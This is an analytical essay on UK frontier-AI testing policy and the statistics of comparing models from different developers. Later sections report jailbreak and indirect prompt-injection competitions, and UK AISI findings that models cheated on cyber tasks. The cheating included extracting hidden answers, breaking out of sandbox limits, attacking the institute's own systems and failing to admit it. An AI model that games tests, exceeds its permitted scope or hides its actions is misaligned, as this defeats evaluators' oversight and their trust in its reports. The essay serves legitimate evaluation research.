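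In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* that developers should not be left to choose whether to give testers access to their models. Voluntary cooperation, the committee wrote, "does not guarantee access to new models before release", nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

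On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent researchers to get advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli wanted the practice to cover open-weight models as well. The argument for early testing is especially strong for these models, since their weights can't be recalled once released. The campaign group ControlAI would go further and make UK AISI an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards.

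A legal duty to submit models for testing could also make comparisons fairer, because no developer could leave its model out. But the law would have to specify the level and timing of access. Otherwise a company could comply by providing only the customer version, with its safeguards on, the day before launch.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the idea in a BBC interview on 6 December. He argued that Britain would be worse off if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", and that no single country could pass such a law. Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose the early access developers now give it voluntarily if a regulator is created, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, citing the Guardian.

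In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) supports this side by pointing out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs foreign models to find and fix flaws in its own systems. Smith also cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures support Smith's argument only weakly. The UK reached 7% without any law on frontier AI, so such a law can't be the cause. The EU has other digital rules besides its AI law, so the four-point difference is at best a rough guide to how a British testing duty might affect releases.

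Another objection is that the science of testing is too young to write into law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate over whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or leave it to a later bill, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. A law that named today's tests would quickly become outdated. Requiring only access to models would reduce this problem, since the institute could change its tests as often as it liked.

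Reynolds is right that the UK has limited leverage over companies based in the US and China. But the UK lost access to new models in September without having passed any law, so keeping testing voluntary doesn't guarantee access either.

A British legal duty to submit models probably wouldn't have helped in September either. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. But Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos 5.1 there, so a duty tied to sales would not have covered it. And if British law required a company to submit a model that the White House had asked it to hold back, the company's simplest option would be to stay out of the British market for a while. A duty would probably work best for widely sold models, which UK AISI can at least test after release, and worst for restricted models, which it has the most trouble getting.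 For restricted models, an understanding with the US government matters more than a statute.

British law does not currently require developers to submit models for testing. In 2024 the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, and in October 2026 Narayan said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

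Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalize those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. But these powers would be a poor substitute for requiring developers to submit models before release, because a developer doesn't usually become a critical supplier until its model is in use.

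For now, the British government prefers an international agreement. It wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to promote a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has outlined plans for the compact to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept the option of acting at home before the talks finish.

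## Making results from different developers comparable

Once an institute has obtained models from several developers, seven things can still differ between one model's test and another's:

- the tasks
- the scaffold
- the computing budget, usually a limit on tokens
- the number of attempts
- the grader and its rules
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the depth of access, especially whether the safeguards are on

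It's easy to give every model the same tasks and the same number of attempts. Other test conditions are harder to make comparable, partly because developers control some of them and partly because the same choice can suit one model better than another.

### Choosing a scaffold

A better scaffold raised one leading model's score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Staff had spent two weeks improving the model's instructions, its tools and the way it handled longer tasks. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed. Some of the gain may be specific to these tasks, because testers who tune and score a scaffold on the same tasks will overestimate the improvement. It is unclear whether UK AISI did this, since it calls the tasks a "development set" in one place but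 says elsewhere that it tuned the scaffold on a separate set.

If staff had tested one company's model with the new scaffold and a rival's with the old one, the gain from the testers' own two weeks of work could have looked like a 10-point lead for the first model. The obvious remedy is to use the same scaffold for every model. CAISI does this in most of its agent tests, using a simple loop called ReAct in which the model acts, sees the result, and acts again.

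But a common scaffold can favor one model over another. Suppose model X scores 50% with a simple loop and 40% with an elaborate planner, while model Y scores 42% and 48%. X leads by 8 points with the loop and trails by 8 with the planner. Tuning the scaffold separately for each model gives 50% for X and 48% for Y, which is a better guide to what each can do. But the result then depends on how much effort the testers put into each model, and they may know one company's models better or have had more help from its engineers. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute asked how much effort to spend on each model and how that would affect comparisons, but left the question open.

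Published measurements differ on how much the scaffold matters. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on a software benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. METR (2026) tried Claude Code with the same model in February, on different software tasks, and found no advantage over the ReAct scaffold; Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resampled results. OpenAI's Codex scaffold didn't clearly help GPT-5 either. One reason may be that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas METR's agents work alone. METR's preliminary results did suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with a more complicated scaffold called Triframe.

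*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that scaffolds differed by only 0–8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, but by up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task. A scaffold that wastes tokens may therefore barely lower a model's score unless the tester sets a tight token budget.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether different scaffolds rank the same models in the same order. They analyzed 30,859 test runs from 22 benchmarks. On their measure of agreement, where 1 would mean that changing the scaffold never disturbs the ranking, benchmarks ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. More tasks would not have helped much. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the reliability of the model rankings would have risen by at most about 0.1. The reason is visible in the formula for the highest reliability that extra tasks can achieve:

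ceiling = V_model / (V_model + V_fit / n)

V_model is the variation due to lasting differences between models, V_fit is the variation due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two kinds of variation are equally large, the ceiling is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. The ceiling doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The measured values are rough, since nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, but the argument doesn't rely on them.

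This suggests that institutes run every model in at least two quite different scaffolds and publish all the scores. If the models rank the same in each, the choice of scaffold probably didn't produce the ranking. An institute that also tunes for each model can give each one the same number of staff days and report that number. International guidance doesn't yet settle the matter. The international network of government AI institutes left agent tests out of its July best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026), citing scaffold design as one of the extra complications. It referred readers to other documents, including the draft announced in CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

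### How much computing to allow

Agent tests limit how many tokens a model can use, and a model that runs out fails the task even if it was about to succeed. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a joint study with the security company Irregular. Each ran its own private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allowed. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million.

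Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the tester has no obvious place to stop, and each further gain costs twice as much as the last. Attempts at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average, and never more than $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550 per model. The study covered only hacking, and UK AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

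Giving every model the same small token budget makes the leading model look closer to its rivals than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from later in 2026, measures this gain with a time horizon, here the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that a model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the strongest models from about 2 hours to about 14. The estimated pace of progress over the previous year was about 60% faster at the larger budget.

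The effect of a larger token budget also varies by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with one scaffold and matched budgets. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on research-level mathematics problems. On a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against tokens for each model instead of a single score. Readers can then compare models at whatever budget they think a real attacker would have.

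Testers must also decide which resource limit to hold equal across models. Suppose model X needs 2 million tokens for a task at $10 per million, and model Y needs 6 million at $2 per million. Only X can finish under a limit of 3 million tokens, and only Y can finish under a limit of $15. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a compromise budget in "weighted tokens", which counts the tokens a model writes at full weight and most of the tokens it reads at a much lower weight. This is closer to cost than a plain token count, but it can't reflect every company's prices.

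### Scoring an attempt

The number of attempts allowed can affect how models compare. In the 2024 test of five models, allowing five tries hid most of the differences in compliance between them. Feedback during an attempt can matter too. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On a very difficult general-knowledge exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Which condition is more realistic depends on the task. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked, but a novice with a faulty laboratory protocol may not.

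The rules also have to cover cheating, which in this context means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in this case the length of task it would complete half the time. The model cheated often. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

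| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

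Applying the same rule to every model is necessary but doesn't make the comparison fair. Counting cheating as failure penalizes a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success rewards a model for finding a bug in the test. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves each model with a different set of tasks, and in this case it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. An institute could publish the result under more than one rule, as METR did, and rerun the affected tasks after fixing them.

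Ordinary grading errors can also favor one side. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found this only because it read the transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done surprisingly badly. It then rescored those tasks.

### Versions, settings and safeguards

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough for a test. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A developer may also offer the same model at several levels of reasoning effort, and Hardy and colleagues treat each level as a separate model.

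With open-weight models, the tester has to decide how to run them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers, in a compressed form that Z.ai seems to serve to customers. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. This check is useful in any comparison across developers, because a model that is set up badly can score as poorly as a weak one.

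The wording of a prompt can change a model's score by more than the gap between models. CAISI ran its math tests with a prompt that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, recommends, and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The five models in CAISI's results scored within four points of one another on those tests, so omitting the prompt could have moved GLM-5.2 from level with its rivals to clearly last.

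Capability and safeguards require separate test setups. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with their external filters off. For the safeguard tests, it turned the filters on to match what the public gets. All the models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them, which may still have lowered the capability scores.

### Comparing two models task by task

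Even when test conditions are as equal as the tester can make them, some of the gap between models may be luck. Testers usually measure this with the standard error, which estimates how much a result would typically vary with a new set of similar tasks. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance.

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks. A solves 60 and B solves 50, including 45 that both solve.

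| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 45 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 |

If the analyst treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −4 to +24 points, so B might really be the better model.

That calculation ignores the fact that the tasks are the same. On 80 of them the models did equally well, so those tasks give no reason to prefer either. All the evidence about which is better comes from the other 20, of which A won 15. Score each task as +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.10, but its standard error is now

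√((0.20 − 0.10²) / 100) ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4 points. The interval narrows to between 1.5 and 18.5 points, and A's lead is unlikely to be luck. To get the same precision from separate sets of tasks, the tester would need about 258 for each model.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method whenever two models answer the same questions. The method works because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If A and B had overlapped on only 30 tasks, the number expected by chance, pairing would not have made the comparison more precise.

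Paired comparison is another good reason to have one body test every company's models. If two developers each publish a total score and a standard error, a reader can compare them by the cruder, unpaired method. The paired method needs both models' results on every task. Developers don't usually publish these, but an institute that tested both models has them.

As with the 2024 science scores, more comparisons mean more false alarms. Comparing five equally good models with one another takes ten tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes fitting a single statistical model to all the results at once instead of testing pairs one at a time.

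### Why repeated runs are not independent evidence

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. Treating ten runs of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence makes the results look far more precise than they are.

The ten runs of one task have a lot in common. If the task happens to involve a programming language that the model knows well, it will probably succeed ten times out of ten, and the tester will have learned about that one task very thoroughly. Miller separates the two sources of luck:

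variance of the average score = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs of each. V_tasks measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and V_runs measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term.

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Ten runs of each task reduce it to 3.2, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 2.9. An analyst who treated the ten runs of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent results would report 1.6 points, half the correct figure, and might wrongly conclude that one model is better than another. Averaging the runs of each task first, then calculating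 the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids this mistake.

Related tasks cause the same problem. When Miller accounted for many questions in a reading test being about the same passages, the standard error tripled. Ten hacking puzzles that all involve the same kind of software flaw likewise provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. At the extreme, one of UK AISI's network attacks is a single task with 32 steps. Running it five times shows how reliably a model can attack that network, which may be what the institute wants to know, but it provides little evidence about other networks.

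### Putting different tasks on one scale

Paired comparison works only on tasks that both models have taken. An institute that has tested models for years will have changed its tasks many times, because old ones become too easy. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, can connect the results. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is

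P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, P is 73% on a task with a discrimination of 1 and 88% on a task with a discrimination of 2.

Two models that were never given the same test can share a scale, as long as other models were given both tests and so link them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 placed 35 models on one scale using 15 benchmarks. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. An extra 400 points raises those odds to 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The same increase would turn a 10% chance into 53%, and a 91% chance into 99%.

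Gaps between percentage scores shrink near the top of a test, and comparing odds deals with this problem. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 points on hacking puzzles (71% to 46%) but by only 5 on graduate-level science questions (96% to 91%). The leads are much more alike when measured in odds, since GPT-5.5's odds of success were 2.9 times those of Opus 4.6 on the puzzles and 2.4 times on the science questions.

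CAISI uses a simplified version in which every task has the same discrimination, because it says this version is simple and predicts results well. This version also assumes that each model has one ability for everything the scale covers, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling number that describes neither skill. CAISI partly avoids this problem by fitting a separate scale for hacking, on which GLM-5.2 resembles a different American model than it does overall.

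*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), whose senior authors work at UK AISI, gives reason to doubt both assumptions, at least for tests of safety. It analyzes answers from 192 models to eight public safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all, counting a safe response as correct. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the simplified version on all eight. These results suggest that CAISI should publish the same check for its own tasks. They don't show that CAISI's scale is wrong, because a test of hacking skill may behave differently from a test of refusals.

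One underlying factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%, so no single quantity could be called safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues labeled the three factors as refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked suspicious, so a developer could raise its model's average on most of these benchmarks by making it refuse almost everything. An institute that ranks companies by an average safety score is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, how many refusals of harmless requests to accept for each harm prevented.

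The method can also make testing much cheaper. A question gives the most information when the model has about an even chance of answering it correctly, so a computer can choose each question based on the answers so far. About ten questions chosen this way reproduced the scores on several of the benchmarks fairly well, at 1–3% of the usual cost. The advantage shrinks in longer tests. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

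Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the answers to check whether a company's service was running the model it claimed to run. They retested 16 services on 500 questions and, by comparing the new answers with earlier ones, correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. An institute that tests rival models over several weeks could use this method to notice, with little extra testing, that one of them has changed.

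### Private and public tasks

All of these methods assume that no model has seen the tasks before. Suppose A and B are equally capable, and each could solve 50 of 100 tasks without having seen them. If A's training data included 20 of the tasks with their solutions, and A would otherwise have solved 10 of those, it might now solve all 20, for a total of 60. A then has the same 10-point lead as in the earlier example, and the lead may well be significant in the paired test. Statistics can't detect the problem because A really does solve the extra tasks, even though those successes don't reflect greater ability.

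Public tasks are especially risky in comparisons between companies, because companies collect different training data and differ in how carefully they remove test questions from it. Private tasks are the standard protection. CAISI wrote its own software-engineering test, PortBench, and doesn't publish it. NIST has also launched a program that tests models on blind data, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Some tasks also have to stay private because their details could help someone cause harm, and UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason.

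Secrecy stops outsiders from finding mistakes, and public benchmarks contain plenty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identified questions whose official answers looked wrong. One question asked why brown rice can't speak correct English. The preferred answer relied on a made-up slang meaning for "brown rice", while the rejected answer correctly called the comparison nonsensical, so a model that was right would have lost a point. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) relays a finding that one of the official scaffolds for a customer-service benchmark included worked examples that overlapped with the test. Outsiders could find these errors because the material was public, but if a government's private test had the same flaws, only its own staff could find them.

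Private tasks don't always stay private. When a tester queries a closed model, the tasks go to the developer's servers. The AI Security Institute has suggested asking companies to promise not to log them. When an institute runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the tasks stay there. After several rounds of testing, the developers of closed models may therefore have had a chance to see tasks that the developers of open models have not.

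An institute can reduce the need for trust without publishing its tasks. CAISI chose its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, so it could not select the ones that made the model look bad. UK AISI writes and reviews its methods and a draft of the report before it gets access to a model. Either institute could also let the other run its private tasks independently, and publish old tasks once they are too easy to be useful. Outsiders would then find some of the mistakes in those tasks, though only after people had relied on the scores.

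## What comparison shows about developers' choices

Testing rival models under the same conditions can help show how much of the difference in their safety comes from their capability and how much comes from how their developers trained and protected them.

A developer can't easily tell from its own models alone whether greater capability or its own choices made them more resistant to attack. Suppose a company's January model resists 50% of attacks and its July model resists 80%. The July model is newer and more capable, and the company also changed its training data, refusal training and filters in between. Any of these could explain the improvement. Now suppose a rival's July model is about as capable but resists only 45%. Capability alone should have made the two July models about equally resistant, so the first company has probably done something that its rival has not.

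The comparison doesn't show which of the developers' choices caused a difference between their models. Companies differ in their data, training methods, model sizes and filters, and a tester sees only the combined effect. The models also have to be equally capable in the area being tested, since two models with the same score on a science exam may differ greatly in hacking skill. UK AISI has used this kind of comparison to reason about both safeguards and cheating, and its argument is much stronger for safeguards.

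### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI's December 2025 trends report compared how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first model took 10 minutes because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

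This large difference is weak evidence about developers' choices. The second model was newer and may have been more capable. The institute named neither model, so readers can't tell whether they came from one company or two. Search times also depend partly on luck, because an expert may happen to try the right idea early. If two models were equally hard to break, one expert worked on each, and the chance of success stayed constant from minute to minute, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. But luck is a less likely explanation here, because one expert needed only a known weakness and the other had to develop something new.

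Another comparison in the same report is more useful because it involves models of about the same age, so general progress over time can't easily explain the difference between them. UK AISI tested two recent models from different providers on the same kind of request, again biological misuse, and experts needed very different amounts of time to jailbreak them. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while other systems took specialists many hours.

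The institute also found that one model could be much harder to break on biological requests than on other harmful requests. General capability can't explain this difference either, because the model is the same. Some safeguards cover only one subject, such as an extra model that detects biological questions, and the developer decides which subjects to cover. But part of the difference comes from the subject itself, because, as UK AISI points out, a category with few innocent uses is easier to block without disrupting ordinary customers.

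UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into developing, testing and deploying them. It points out that safeguards improved after specific additions, including new safety training at OpenAI, real-time monitoring at Anthropic, and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks, and that companies choose which of their systems get their most advanced safeguards. Open-weight models also fit this explanation, since their safeguards are easy to remove and experts break them very quickly.

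The institute has worked with the leading companies on their safeguards, so it probably knows more about their efforts than it can publish, but it gives no figures for staff time or spending. Without them, an outsider can't check whether the companies that worked hardest got the best results, and the reasoning could become circular, with a safeguard counted as well resourced because it took a long time to break. A company could also spend heavily on a method that works badly.

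### Whether capability protects a model

UK AISI also looked for a direct link between capability and resistance to attack. As a measure of capability, it used models' scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and compared them with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

During the competition, in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by leaking private data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a joint paper by UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI, describes the results for 22 models. It is a little more cautious than the trends report and reports a "non-negligible negative correlation", meaning that attacks succeeded somewhat less often on more capable models.

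An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31. If the calculation covers the 19 models on which the researchers later reran selected attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to +0.17, so the true link could be fairly strong or absent. The result shows that capability is a poor guide to how robust a particular model is, though capability may still affect robustness.

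Comparisons between individual models are more convincing. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. All four are OpenAI models, so a company with enough models can sometimes find useful pairs to compare among its own.

A second competition shows how a company's own models could also mislead it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to plant instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

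Across all 13 models in the competition, the correlation between capability and attack success rate was about −0.31 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Someone who tested only Anthropic's three models might conclude that capability protects against attack, because attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5, the least capable, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable.

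Some of that last gap arises because Kimi K2 can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Attacks on Gemini succeeded especially often in these scenarios, 16.2% of the time. Participants also chose which models to attack, although each saw the models under random false names and so couldn't deliberately target one company.

To compare the models more fairly, Dziemian and colleagues took a fixed set of attacks that had each worked on at least one model and reran them on every model, leaving out image-based attacks where necessary. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% on Kimi K2 and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The set slightly favors the most resistant models, because more of the attacks came from models that were easy to break, but this is unlikely to explain the 18-fold difference between Gemini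 and Claude.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. CAISI, the American center, helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise emphasizes that the models differed sharply and that the differences did not consistently follow capability. The original competition results support this. The highest attack success rate among the three Claude models was less than three times the lowest, compared with 17 times across all 13 models. However, a company's position can change quickly. The same fixed attacks succeeded only 16% of the time on Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro.

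### Which models cheated in hacking tests

Cheating can distort a model's score, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, but testers can also measure cheating directly. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* compared five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the institute's cyber tasks. Each model had to find a hidden flag while following a set of rules. The institute counted a shortcut as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the task's scope. The label doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

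Another language model read the record of each run and flagged any attempt to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

| Model | Developer | Runs with detected cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
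| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

The models also cheated in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the OpenAI models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models more often got around the restrictions of their test environment.

UK AISI saw no clear relationship between how capable models were and how often they cheated. It inferred that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, substantially affect the cheating rate. That is plausible, but these five rates are weak evidence for it.

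#### Whether the rates really differ

The highest and lowest rates are 6.3 percentage points apart. If every run were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.141 × 0.859 / 475 + 0.078 × 0.922 / 475) ≈ 0.020

or about 2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 10.3 points. Correcting for the ten possible pairs among five models widens the interval to about 0.7 to 12 points, which still excludes zero.

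But the runs are probably not independent, since they are likely to include repeated attempts at the same tasks. For equal-sized groups of runs, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If the 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks, for example, and the correlation were 0.5, the variance would triple. The interval for the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would then run from about −0.5 to 13.2 points, so the two models might cheat equally often. Any increase in variance beyond a factor of about 2.6 is enough to bring zero into the interval.

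However, UK AISI might get a narrower interval from a paired analysis if all five models attempted the same tasks, as the equal number of runs suggests.

#### Whether the cause is training

Even if the rates do differ, the lack of a trend with capability is only weak evidence that capability and cheating are unrelated. With only five models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderately strong link. All five were also among the leading models of their time, so they cover a fairly narrow range of capability.

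Capability could also affect cheating in two opposite ways. A stronger model can find more shortcuts, but it also needs them less because it can solve more tasks honestly. If the two effects roughly cancel, testers will see no trend even though capability matters a great deal. The cyber study includes an extreme case, a task that had no honest solution because the institute had set it up incorrectly. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems.

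GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are probably the two companies' most closely matched models in capability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both were close to the limit of what its standard cyber tasks could measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. On a harder simulated attack on a company network, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

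These two models are the best pair to compare if the aim is to hold capability constant. Their cheating rates differ by 3.6 points, with a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 7.3 points even assuming all the runs were independent. So the comparison that best fits UK AISI's argument doesn't clearly show a difference.

Pooling each company's models gives a somewhat clearer result. The OpenAI models cheated in 12.7% of runs and the Anthropic models in 8.4%, a gap of 4.3 points, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.8 points if the runs are independent. If the variance were three times as large, the interval would just reach zero. More important, a claim about the two companies rests on five models, however many times the institute ran each one. If the company made no difference, Anthropic's two models would still have the two lowest rates one time in ten. And with only two companies, nobody can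 tell whether Anthropic's rate was unusually low or OpenAI's unusually high.

#### What the monitor could miss

UK AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. If it missed the same share for every model, the order of the models would not change, but it may have caught a larger share of the cheating by some models than by others. For example, if it caught every case from GPT-5.4 but only 55% of those from Mythos Preview, the two models would have the same true rate.

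There is some reason to worry about this, because the amount of written reasoning varied by model. The institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it adjusts how much it writes as it goes. Missing reasoning could hide a cheating attempt or an innocent explanation for an action that looked like cheating. It is hard to say which error is more common, and therefore which company benefits.

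Asking the models about their behavior would not have fixed the problem. When UK AISI asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

#### When the order reverses

The incident that led UK AISI to pause its testing later that month suggests the opposite. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the 122 runs covered seven models.

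These results don't justify ranking the companies either. All the runs were attempts at a single challenge, the 19 actions came from only ten runs, and Mythos 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview. But the results would have badly surprised a reader who took the earlier rates to mean that Anthropic's models follow rules better than OpenAI's.

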